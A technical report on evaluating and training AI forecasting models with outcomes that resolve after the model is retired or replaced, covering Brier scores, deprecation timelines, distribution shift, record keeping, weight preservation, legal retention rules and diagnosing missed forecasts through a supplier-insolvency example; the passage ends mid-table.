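# Learning from outcomes that arrive after an AI model has been replaced

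## Outcomes that arrive after the model has been replaced

Grading by resolved outcomes means judging and training AI models by scoring their answers against what later happens in the world. Weather forecasting is a familiar example. A forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, and the score depends on whether a rain gauge records any that day. A language model can be scored the same way when it gives a probability for an election result, a court ruling or a bankruptcy. This differs from having people or other models read an answer and rate it.

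A forecast about next year can't be checked until next year, and by then the developer may have withdrawn or altered the model that made it, or released a better one. Whoever trains or evaluates the later model then has the correct answer to a question that was put to a different model, possibly in circumstances that no longer hold.

In this report, the *old model* is the version that made the prediction or took the action. The *successor* is the later version, or a different model, that someone now wants to train or judge. The *decision date* is the day of the prediction or action, the *resolution date* is the day the outcome becomes known, and the *delay* is the time between them. In machine learning, a label is the correct answer attached to an example. A *stale label* is an outcome that arrives after a successor has replaced the old model, or after the circumstances of the decision have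 changed.

### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

Suppose a manufacturer buys parts from several hundred suppliers. It uses a language model to estimate the probability that each supplier will file for insolvency within twelve months, and to advise the purchasing department whether to renew the contract, bring in a second supplier for the same part, or replace the supplier. On 1 September 2025 the model estimates that one supplier, a foundry, has a 20 per cent chance of insolvency and recommends bringing in a second supplier. The manufacturer follows the advice. In the last week of August 2026 the foundry files for insolvency.

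In September 2025 nobody could have known whether 20 per cent was a good estimate. A credit analyst might have found the model's reasoning sensible, or preferred 10 per cent, but would have been working from the same accounts as the model. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about using one language model to judge another, since the judge re-evaluates information that the first model already had and can pass on its own biases. The filing in August is new evidence, and grading the estimate against it requires no expertise, which matters most where the model has more expertise than its graders.

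The usual score for a forecast of this kind is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The foundry forecast scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent to everything. If the foundry had survived, the same forecast would have scored (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04.

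The Brier score also rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the model's forecast is *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is due to luck and doesn't depend on the forecast. The first is zero only when the forecast equals the true chance, so that is where the expected score is lowest (best). If the true chance is 20 per cent, a forecast of 20 per cent has an expected score of 0.16, compared with about 0.18 for a forecast of 5 per cent.

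That gap of 0.02 is small compared with the difference between 0.04 and 0.64 that chance alone can produce on a single question, so one outcome is very little evidence of how good a model is. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, therefore gives language models 1,000 questions about future events every other Sunday. In the first published results, on a subset of 200 questions, experienced human forecasters averaged 0.096, a sample of the general public 0.121, and the best language model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122.

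Developers can use outcomes to train a model as well as to grade it, usually through reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers with higher rewards more likely. When the answers are forecasts, the reward can be a score computed from the outcome once it is known.

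Turtel and colleagues at Lightning Rod Labs did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They took 5,120 questions about events days to several weeks ahead, and let the model see only news published before each decision date. The model made four attempts at each question. They graded each attempt with a logarithmic score, which is similar to the Brier score but penalises confident errors more heavily. Training then made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored above the average of the four. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell from 0.247, hardly better than answering 50 per cent to every question, to 0.179.

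The experiment has two limitations as evidence about late outcomes. All the events had already resolved when training began, so it did not test a loop in which a deployed model learns from its own forecasts as they come due. It also still relied on judgement, because a second language model read the later news and decided what had happened, and its mistakes added noise to the training data. However, establishing whether a firm filed for insolvency is far easier than judging in advance whether a forecast of 20 per cent was right.

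### Retired, retrained or surpassed

A year is long enough for any of three things to happen to the manufacturer's model, and they leave different possibilities open.

The model may have been *retired*, so that nobody can query it. Requests to a retired model fail under the definitions in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists retirement dates for the company's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, has a version date of 5 August 2025, and Anthropic retired it on 5 August 2026. Every twelve-month forecast it made through Anthropic's own service therefore ended on or after the day it was retired. If the manufacturer had been using Opus 4.1, the foundry's filing would have come almost three weeks too late for the manufacturer to query the model again.

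Retiring a model ends access to it but doesn't necessarily destroy it. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It also concedes that researchers lose models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. In the meantime, a developer may be able to run a model that its customers can no longer use. With open models such as Qwen3-32B, anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can go on using them.

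A *retrained* model can still be queried, but its weights have changed since the decision date. In the experiment with Qwen3-32B, for example, the model scored 0.247 before training and 0.179 after on identical questions, so a track record compiled with the original weights would have badly understated the retrained model's performance. A developer can change the weights and keep the product name, so the name doesn't show whether the model has been retrained.

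Customers who retrain a commercial model on their own outcomes also depend on the developer's schedule. OpenAI shuts down these customised versions together with the base model they are built on, and from 6 January 2027 it will no longer let even existing customers start new training jobs on its self-service platform. A manufacturer that had planned to retrain its own version of an OpenAI model on each year's insolvencies would have to find another way.

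A *surpassed* model still runs with its weights unchanged, but nobody would choose it for new work. Anthropic still lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, as active, although it has since released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. This is the mildest form of replacement, because the developer can still ask the model new questions and compare its answers with its successor's. It is often temporary. For stable models on its cloud platform, Google announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out.

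### How many generations pass before the outcome arrives

The number of model generations that pass between a decision and its outcome is the delay divided by the interval between releases. The result depends on which interval one uses, and several are reasonable.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured how long models from across the field stay in first place on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models led after it up to June 2026, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks. The lead has kept changing since then, and Globaia's chart of Epoch's scores shows Claude Fable 5.2 in first place in November 2026.

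The seven-week figure measures how soon any developer releases a better model. It probably overstates the pace a little, because Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Epoch acknowledges that several leads would lengthen moderately under a stricter rule. A company that stays with one developer's product line sees slower turnover. Epoch lists six versions of Claude Opus between 22 May 2025 and 28 May 2026, an average of one every 74 days.

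Companies take longer still to retire a model. OpenAI has set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, and 1 April 2027 for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Both will have been available for about sixteen months. Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists a release date of 5 February 2025 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and an earliest possible shutdown date of 1 June 2026, just under sixteen months later. Anthropic's recent models have been available for somewhat less time, about thirteen months for Claude Opus 4 and fourteen for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it retired on 30 November 2026. Outliers include the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, which lasted less than four months, and OpenAI's o3, which will have lasted almost twenty.

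If a model makes predictions at an even rate from its release to its retirement, the share whose outcomes arrive after retirement equals the delay between prediction and outcome divided by the model's service life, up to 100 per cent. With a twelve-month delay and a service life of sixteen months, that share is 12/16, or three quarters. Only predictions from the model's first four months have outcomes that arrive before it is retired.

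| Delay | New leaders on Epoch's index (one every seven weeks) | New Claude Opus versions (one every 74 days) | Outcomes that arrive after retirement (sixteen months of service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Three months | 1.9 | 1.2 | 19% |
| One year | 7.4 | 4.9 | 75% |
| Four years | 30 | 20 | 100% |

With a one-day delay, the problem hardly exists, and developers can treat outcomes as feedback on the model they are running. After three months, the old model is usually no longer the leader but still answers queries. After a year, it has usually been replaced. The four-year row is less reliable than the others because it assumes that the present pace will continue, and the record since 2023 is uneven. Dividing the 39 months from GPT-4's release to June 2026 by seven weeks gives about 24 leaders, whereas Epoch counted 18, mostly because GPT-4 led for so long. For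 planning, the difference between 20 and 30 generations hardly matters. A four-year question posed in late 2022 resolves in late 2026, and the model that answered it predates GPT-4.

Notice periods do not help much, because the promised minimums are shorter than the delay in the manufacturer's forecasts. OpenAI promises at least six months' warning before retiring its generally available models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Anthropic also publishes a date before which it will not retire each active model, but for its newest models that date is one year after release. If someone uses one of these models to make a twelve-month forecast a week after its release, the guarantee will end before the outcome is known.

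ForecastBench includes delays like these by design. For questions that it generates from datasets, such as conflict statistics or share prices, Karger and colleagues ask each model for eight forecasts that differ only in their resolution date, which falls 7, 30, 90, 180, 365, 1,095, 1,825 or 3,650 days (ten years) after the forecasts are due. The published comparison covers only the four shortest horizons.

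The researchers tested the 20 June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in that comparison. None of its three-year forecasts can resolve before June 2027, and none of its ten-year forecasts before June 2034. Anthropic retired the model on 28 October 2025, so it will have been out of service for at least one and a half years when the three-year outcomes arrive and at least eight and a half when the ten-year outcomes do. Good Judgment, a forecasting firm, reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved so far and that those lean towards the shortest horizons, so current evidence about language models' forecasting skill mostly covers short-term forecasts.

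### What changes in the world meanwhile

A stale label can mislead even when the old model is still running, because the conditions that produced the outcome may differ from those in which the successor will work. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) follows an established division of such changes into three types. In its notation, X is the features of a case (here, a supplier's accounts, industry and country) and Y is the outcome (here, insolvency or survival).

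The first kind is a change in P(X), the distribution of cases. If the manufacturer moves much of its purchasing from Germany to Vietnam, most of the suppliers the successor has to assess will be of a type the old model rarely assessed. The old outcomes remain true of German foundries, but few of them are relevant to the new cases.

The second is a change in P(Y), how often the outcome occurs. For example, interest rates rise and twice as many suppliers fail, though the failing suppliers look much like those that failed before. Predicted probabilities from a model trained on the earlier years will tend to be too low for all kinds of suppliers.

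In the third kind, the relation between cases and outcomes, P(Y | X), changes. Suppose heavy short-term debt used to be a warning sign, but the government then begins to guarantee such loans. Firms that would once have failed now survive with the same accounts. The old outcomes can do harm because the successor learns from them a connection that no longer holds. Real events usually involve more than one kind of change. For instance, when failures become more common overall, the probability of failure for any given set of accounts normally rises too.

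The distinction matters for grading because some measures change even when the model has become neither better nor worse. Suppose the model flags 80 per cent of the suppliers that go on to fail and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the healthy ones. Among 1,000 suppliers of which 50 fail, it produces 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so 30 per cent of its warnings are right. If 100 fail, it produces 80 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so 47 per cent are right. The apparent improvement comes entirely from the increase in failures. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend monitoring the share of failures that the model catches and the share of healthy cases it leaves alone, since a change in how often failures occur does not by itself alter either rate.

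### Outcomes of predictions and outcomes of actions

On 1 September 2025 the manufacturer's model stated a probability and recommended a second supplier. The forecast and the recommendation have different kinds of outcome, and most of what a successor model can learn depends on that difference.

An outcome can grade any model that answers the question, because it does not depend on the prediction. The foundry would have filed for insolvency whatever the model had predicted, and even if nobody had asked. The old model's 20 per cent scores 0.64. If the manufacturer puts the same question to a successor, with the same accounts and no later news, and the successor gives 60 per cent, it scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. The comparison is fair as long as the successor has not learned the outcome from its training text. The manufacturer can grade the successor without access to the old model, provided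 that someone kept the question.

An outcome is evidence about the action that was taken. The manufacturer lost four days of production when the foundry closed with the second supplier in place, so that loss is evidence about bringing in a second supplier. Suppose that the successor, shown the same file, would have replaced the foundry outright. The manufacturer might then have lost no days, or the replacement might have delivered faulty castings for half a year. Nobody observed that outcome, and waiting will not reveal it. The four-day loss can be used to evaluate the successor only if the successor would have done what the old model did, or if the old model chose among actions with known probabilities, so that statistical reweighting can partly make up for the missing outcome.

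In lending, a question about what follows an action is easily confused with a prediction. A bank that asks whether an applicant would repay a loan is asking what would happen if it granted the loan, and it sees the answer only if it does. Prati and de Faria mention credit and medical screening as settings in which labels appear only for the candidates that the model accepted, so the model's decisions hide the outcomes for the rest. A successor graded only on the visible cases is therefore graded on a sample that the old model selected.

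A practical check is whether the outcome would have become known, and would have been the same, whatever anyone did with the model's answer. The foundry's insolvency meets the first condition because filings are public. The question "Will the foundry deliver on time next year?" does not, because there will be deliveries to observe only if the manufacturer renews the contract.

A prediction can affect the outcome it predicts. When the manufacturer brought in a second supplier, the foundry lost orders, which could have tipped such a small firm into insolvency. If so, the 20 per cent forecast helped to cause the insolvency, and the foundry might have survived if the model had forecast 2 per cent. Turtel and colleagues restrict their method to outcomes that are independent of the model, such as elections and court decisions. When a forecast influences the people who read it, the outcome depends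 partly on the forecast and can be used to grade a successor model only with the same caution as the outcome of an action.

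## What to save when the decision is made

The manufacturer can use the foundry's insolvency to grade a successor model only if it still knows what it asked in September 2025, what information the model had, and what the purchasing department did with the answer. These are easy to save on the day of the decision, but some can't be recovered a year later. The table shows an illustrative record, assuming the manufacturer was using Claude Opus 4.1.

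| Item | Entry for the foundry | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the foundry file for insolvency between 1 September 2025 and 31 August 2026? | Putting the same question to a successor |
| Resolution rule | Yes if the public insolvency register shows a filing dated within the period. A debt settlement out of court counts as No. | Grading that doesn't depend on who does it |
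| Decision date | 1 September 2025 | Separating what the model could have known from later news |
| Information the model saw | Accounts for 2024, payment history since 2022, a credit report, three news articles from a web search; full copies of each | A fair comparison with a successor; finding out why a forecast missed |
| Output | 20 per cent; bring in a second supplier | Scoring the old model at all |
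| Reasoning | Full text. Main points: margins are falling, but the bank will probably renew a loan due in March 2026 | Telling a fact the model overlooked from one it misjudged |
| Alternatives considered | Renew the contract; replace the foundry | Knowing which other actions a successor could have chosen |
| Action probability | Second supplier 0.70, renew 0.20, replace 0.10, estimated from 20 runs | Reweighting old results to evaluate a successor that acts differently |
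| Model version and settings | claude-opus-4-1-20250805, default temperature, full text of the instructions | Attributing the result to a particular model; repeating the run |
| What people did | Purchasing approved a second supplier on 8 September; the foundry heard of it in October; first deliveries in January 2026 | Linking the outcome to the action that preceded it |

The manufacturer adds the outcome, its date and a copy of the register entry when they become available. Until then the foundry is a *pending case*, one whose outcome nobody knows yet.

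The resolution rule has to be precise because whoever applies it will already know what happened. Suppose that in July 2026 the bank had cancelled part of the foundry's debt to keep it in business. A manager who liked the model could argue that this was not insolvency, which would give the 20 per cent forecast a score of 0.04. If a manager who distrusted the model successfully argued that it was, the score would be 0.64. The rule in the table settles in advance whether a debt cancellation like this counts as insolvency.

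The written reasoning is useful because it shows that the model detected the loan. It doesn't prove that the loan affected the forecast, because a language model's stated reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer.

The *action probability* is the probability with which the old model chose the action it took. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same file can lead to different recommendations on different runs. In the example, the manufacturer ran the request 20 times and followed the first answer. Fourteen runs recommended a second supplier, which gives an estimate of 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.10. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the probability of rare actions, since an action that never came up could still have a probability of up to 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). If the manufacturer had followed the majority of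 the 20 runs instead of the first answer, it would have chosen a second supplier almost every time, and the action probability would have been close to 1. Software that draws the action at random, using probabilities the company has set, would give exact figures, but few purchasing departments would accept that for an important supplier.

The last row matters because people don't always do what the model recommends. If the purchasing department had ignored the advice and renewed the contract, 0.70 would be the wrong probability to attach to the lost production. The date the foundry heard about the second supplier helps show whether the forecast contributed to the insolvency. If the foundry was already failing to pay wages before October, the loss of orders can't have started its troubles.

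The record should contain the instructions themselves, because a reference to text stored on the provider's servers can expire. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts on its servers, then scheduled the feature to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told them to move the text into their own software. Settings can disappear too. In the October 2026 version of its programming interface, Anthropic removed temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Customers could still set it for Opus 4.1, and the probability of the model choosing a given action depended on it.

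### Frozen copies of the sources

A link leads to whatever the publisher shows on the day someone opens it. Publishers delete pages or revise them without changing the date. Anthropic's list of model retirements has an entry for 13 August 2025 that recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Sonnet 5.5 only came out in September 2026. Anyone who saved the link and later gave the page to a model as evidence from August 2025 would be including information from 13 months later. The foundry case would be worse, because a company profile opened in September 2026 would probably mention the insolvency, and a successor that read it would know the outcome before answering the question.

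A link may be enough when the delay is short. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models on predictions about the following day. The system stores the web address where each outcome should appear and checks it about 24 hours later. However, it saves what the model's searches returned rather than relying on links to those results.

A frozen copy is the complete file or text as the model received it, saved on the decision date. The manufacturer can store with each copy a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. The manufacturer can use the copies to show a successor model the same evidence the old model had. It can also use them to determine whether a fact was missing from the file or the old model had it but gave it too little weight.

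The copies take up little space. For 400 suppliers with 25 documents each, at one megabyte per document, the copies for a year's forecasts total ten gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Licences can be a bigger obstacle, because credit agencies and news archives may restrict how long a customer can keep their material.

Frozen copies work less well when the model looks for its own information. Suppose the search on the foundry returned ten articles, the old model opened three, and one of the other seven reported unpaid wages. A successor might have opened that one, but it can't if the manufacturer saved only what the old model read. Han and colleagues make a related objection, that a model trained on evidence someone collected beforehand never learns what to look for. Saving all ten articles takes little more storage and gives the successor some choice, though only among the results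 of the old model's search.

### What preserved weights add

With a complete record, the manufacturer can score the old model and put the same question to a successor. But to find out what the old model would have answered if the question had been different, someone has to run the model again, which requires its weights.

The most useful experiment is to repeat the question with one input changed. The old model's reasoning mentioned a loan due in March 2026, so the manufacturer can delete the loan from the file and ask for the forecast again. If the forecast falls from about 20 per cent to 8 per cent, the loan had a large influence, but if it stays near 20 per cent, the loan had little, whatever the reasoning suggested. The manufacturer needs to run each version of the file several times because the answers vary.

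Preserved weights also make it possible to ask the old model new questions later. In 2027 the manufacturer might wish it had asked about late deliveries as well as insolvency. If it has frozen files from 2025, it can ask the old model then, because the model's training text ended too early to include the outcomes. The weights are of limited use without the rest of the record, because the model's answers also depend on its instructions, tools and settings.

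Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, commits the company to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of any it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic calls this a small and low-cost step. The company says it still retires models because keeping them available to the public is much more expensive, with a cost that rises roughly in line with the number of models it runs. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to keep the transcripts along with the company's analysis. These interview records do not replace a customer's record of individual forecasts.

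According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through its API. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because users and researchers were fond of its character, and it has not committed to doing the same for other models. A company can therefore still request access to rerun forecasts it made with Opus 3, but Anthropic has made no such offer for Opus 4.1.

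OpenAI makes no promise about weights in its deprecation policy. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging with OpenAI's sales team to pay for dedicated capacity. In late 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, though he had not surveyed them systematically.

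A company that uses an open model can save the weights itself instead of relying on a promise that someone else will. The weights of Qwen3-32B take up about 65 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the company can store them with its records. Running the model takes specialised hardware, but the company can rent that when it needs it.

### Losing access to a hosted model

When a developer retires a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's computers, outside customers keep only what they saved. They can no longer change an input and rerun a forecast, or estimate an action probability they forgot to record. They also can't run the old model and its successor side by side on new cases to see how much of a change in results comes from the model and how much from the world.

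Access can also end at different times in different places. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, the company scheduled o3's removal from ChatGPT for 26 August 2026, while customers of its programming interface can use the model until 11 December. An employee who makes forecasts in a chat window may therefore lose the model before the company's software does. OpenAI gave only 30 days' notice before removing GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on some of their platforms, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still be available there.

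The notice period is the last chance to fill gaps in the record. When Anthropic announced the retirement of Opus 4.1 on 5 June 2026, the foundry forecast was nine months old and still pending. The manufacturer had 61 days left to use the model. Anthropic and OpenAI advise customers to use this time to test the replacement on their own tasks. A company waiting for outcomes should also rerun its pending cases on the old model, changing the inputs in the ways it is most likely to want to test later, and save the results. It has to guess at these changes because it doesn't yet know which forecasts will be wrong.

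### Legal retention periods

A company that keeps records only as long as the law requires may delete them before the outcomes arrive. The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and technical documentation, and the EU amended it in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current wording.

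The rules on logs and documentation discussed here cover only *high-risk* AI systems. This legal category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as well as some safety components of regulated products. The manufacturer's model assesses companies, so it probably falls outside this category.

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it, must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, sets a different period. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties but did not change the periods. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing on the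 changes, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

If the manufacturer had kept its log of the foundry forecast for only six months, it would have deleted the log in March 2026, more than five months before the filing. When an outcome takes four years to arrive, the six-month minimum ends three and a half years too early. A regulator could argue that six months is not an appropriate period for a system whose predictions take a year to check, but the articles on logs do not mention outcome delays.

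Ten years is long enough for most outcomes, but that rule covers documents about the system as a whole, such as its design, quality management and certificates, and not individual forecasts or the weights. The logs may not contain much of the foundry record either. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. For all others, it requires logs of events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring operation. A provider could meet that requirement without storing the documents the model read or the probabilities of its actions.

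### Privacy and storage

Privacy is a stronger reason than disk space for keeping less. Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker (2024), in *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)*, studied models that predict which American pupils will finish high school. They point out that training such a model invades privacy more than using it does, because training requires an organisation to keep identifiable personal data for years. To predict graduation for pupils who entered ninth grade in 2023, an organisation has to train on pupils who entered by 2019, because later ones had not yet had time to graduate. A clean test, in which the test pupils enter only after the training outcomes are known, needs eight years of data, or 24 years for predictions about first-graders.

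Esbenshade and colleagues suggest that organisations could hold less data if their models stay accurate without annual retraining, as most of the models in their study did. That would reduce the problem, but someone still has to check that a model has stayed accurate, and the researchers could do so only because they had records on about 740,000 pupils going back to 2005. An organisation that deletes its records early will not know when its model stops working, and will have no data to train a successor.

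An organisation can partly protect people's privacy by replacing names with codes, storing the key separately, and destroying the key once it has matched each case to its outcome. This works well for tables of grades or payments, but less well for the letters, articles and reports that a language model reads. Other details in these texts can identify a person, and removing them changes the input and perhaps the model's answer.

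An organisation can also keep fewer cases, as long as it chooses them at random before the outcomes are known. A random fifth of the manufacturer's records would give a noisier but unbiased estimate of the old model's accuracy. If the manufacturer kept files only on the suppliers that failed, every forecast below 100 per cent would look too low.

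## Working out why an old prediction missed

The old model gave the foundry a 20 per cent chance of insolvency, and the foundry failed. The lesson for a successor depends on why the forecast was so far from the outcome. Five causes are possible, and several can operate at once.

| Cause | What it would mean for the foundry | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20 per cent was right, and this was the one case in five | Similar suppliers failed about as often as the model predicted |
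| Poor reasoning | The file showed more danger than the model inferred from it | The model was too optimistic about many suppliers with the same warning sign |
| Wrong assumption about an input | A figure the model took as given, such as next year's electricity price, turned out wrong | The forecast changes a lot when the model gets the actual figure |
| Unforeseeable change | Something happened after September 2025 that nobody had reason to expect | Other forecasters missed it too |
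| Effect of the prediction | The manufacturer acted on the forecast and so weakened the foundry | The trouble began after the foundry heard about the second supplier |

Economists also sort their forecasting errors by cause. In a 2024 review of its inflation projections, the European Central Bank lists wrong assumptions about inputs, unexpected shocks, faults in its models and poor expert judgement.

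A training procedure that rewards low Brier scores penalises the 20 per cent forecast equally in all five cases. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over thousands of forecasts, but the other causes don't, so a developer has to identify them before deciding which outcomes to train on.

### One failed 80 per cent forecast

The old model gave the foundry a 20 per cent chance of insolvency, so its 80 per cent forecast of survival failed. If a model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often events happen, one in five such forecasts should fail. Forecasts from an overconfident model whose 80 per cent forecasts come true only 60 per cent of the time fail twice as often. Someone who began by thinking the old model equally likely to be either kind should therefore, after this one failure, raise the chance that it is overconfident from one half to two thirds. This is a small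 change, given the forecast's poor score of 0.64.

A group of forecasts is much more informative than a single one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of a manufacturer's 400 suppliers had a bank loan due within the year, and the old model gave each of them a 20 per cent chance of insolvency. If that was right, about 12 should have failed, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 3.1. Instead 19 failed, and luck alone would produce 19 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. The model gave the other 340 suppliers an average chance of 3 per cent, and 10 of them failed, almost exactly as predicted, so the problem seems to be with how the model handled loans.

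This calculation assumes that suppliers fail independently, but their failures are correlated because they share banks, customers and energy markets. A correlation of only 0.05 between each pair of suppliers would double the standard deviation to 6.2, which would make 19 failures unremarkable. When one shock brings down many firms, their failures are closer to one missed prediction than to many separate ones.

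The manufacturer has to define its groups by something it knew on the decision date, such as the loan, the supplier's country or a phrase in the model's reasoning, not by whether the suppliers failed. It should also be suspicious of patterns it finds by searching, because if it tries twenty groupings, it can expect about one to look significant at the 5 per cent level by luck. It therefore needs to check the finding about loans against next year's forecasts.

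When several forecasts have missed, their saved reasoning may reveal a shared mistake. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving language models recent news sometimes made their forecasts worse. The causes it gives include anchoring on rumours, giving too much weight to the latest events, and letting the meaning of a term in the question drift. A reader can count how often each fault occurs. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) inspected 500 wrong answers to mathematics and physics questions and attributed 51 per cent to misused theory, 42 per cent to misreading the problem and 7 per cent to miscalculation. The manufacturer should also read the reasoning behind some successful forecasts, because if the model relied on rumours just as often when it was right, rumours don't explain the misses.

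### Re-running a forecast with the inputs that occurred

Climate scientists have had to judge predictions over much longer delays. A climate model calculates how temperature responds to greenhouse gases and other influences, but someone has to supply an estimate of future emissions, which depend on economic growth, technology and policy. A projection can miss because either the model's physics or the emissions estimate was wrong.

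Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, separated errors in the models from errors in their assumed inputs, such as future emissions, for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared projected with observed warming from publication to 2017 or the projection's end date, whichever came first. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations, in that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero.

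They then corrected for the assumed emissions. Emissions warm the planet through *radiative forcing*, the change they cause in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. The researchers calculated how much warming each projection implied per unit of forcing, and did the same for the real world:

implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

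The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. Its middle scenario, which they considered most plausible, projected about 54 per cent more warming than occurred. But it also assumed forcing would rise 27 per cent faster than it did, largely because it overestimated methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the model's response to forcing was about 21 per cent too strong, so the overestimated forcing accounts for more than half of the error. Hausfather and colleagues found that the remaining difference was within the uncertainty of the observations.

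The number of consistent projections rose from ten to 14 because five that had missed became consistent and one that had been right, published by Mitchell in 1970, became inconsistent. Several models of the 1970s left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. They also assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, ignoring the heat that the oceans absorb, which made their response too strong. The two errors offset each other, so the projected temperatures were about right. Someone who diagnosed only the misses would not have found these errors. The correction left the mean skill score unchanged at 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no change.

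Dividing warming by forcing is reliable only when projected and actual forcing have roughly similar histories. Hansen's low-emissions scenario failed the corrected test, although the middle scenario from the same model passed. In the low-emissions scenario, forcing hardly changed after 2000, unlike in the real world. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel, later charted some of the projections with and without the correction in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

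Hausfather and colleagues used published formulas, tables and graphs instead of rerunning the old climate models. They could do this because warming is roughly proportional to forcing. No such rule connects a language model's inputs to its forecasts, so the manufacturer has to run the model itself. Suppose the credit report in the foundry's file assumed an electricity price of €80 per megawatt-hour, and the actual price averaged €130. The manufacturer would correct that one figure, without adding later news, and run the model again. If the forecast rises from 20 to 50 per cent, the price assumption explains much of the miss. Opus 4.1 is already retired, so this works only if the manufacturer tried several prices while it still had access.

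Wrong inputs can account for most of an institution's forecast errors. In 2022 the ECB attributed about three quarters of its recent inflation forecast errors to its assumptions, particularly about energy prices. By 2023 it found that energy prices still explained a significant but shrinking share of the error, so a growing share needed another explanation.

### What the model could have known

Only inputs that the model took as given should be corrected in this way. The foundry's loan is different. The file said that it was due in March 2026, and judging whether the bank would renew it was part of the model's task. A re-run can still help to locate the error. Suppose the old model gives an 8 per cent chance of insolvency when told that the bank will renew, and 88 per cent when told that it will refuse. Its original forecast then fits an 85 per cent chance of renewal:

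0.85 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.88 = 0.20

The model correctly predicted what a refusal would do to the foundry. Counting the refusals among the 60 suppliers with loans due would show whether 15 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of refusal. If banks refused nine of them, the estimate was right and the foundry was unlucky. If they refused 18, or 30 per cent, the expected share of insolvencies rises to 32 per cent, which matches the 19 failures out of 60.

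The model then underestimated refusals, either through poor reasoning or because of a change nobody could foresee. To judge which, the manufacturer has to look at what was public by 1 September 2025. If a survey that August had reported that banks planned to lend less, a good forecaster would have used it. If a large bank collapsed without warning in January 2026, the model could hardly have done better. Other forecasts from the same date, such as the suppliers' credit ratings, also help. If the rating agencies were equally optimistic, an unforeseeable change becomes more likely, though the agencies may have made the same mistake as the model.

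Even an unforeseeable shock should have some effect on training. Nobody could have named the bank that would fail in January, but banks do fail occasionally, and a good forecast allows for that every year. A successor trained only on calm years will underestimate the probability of insolvency, and one trained only on the crisis year will overestimate it.

### Two models, two sets of questions

Diagnosing misses shows what went wrong with the old model. A developer also wants to know whether the successor is better, and comparing the scores that each model earned in its own period can be misleading. Suppose a developer gives its current model a new set of yes-or-no questions every year. The old model scored 0.20 on its questions and the successor scores 0.20 on the new ones, which suggests no progress. The developer then has each model answer the other's questions. These Brier scores are invented:

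| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
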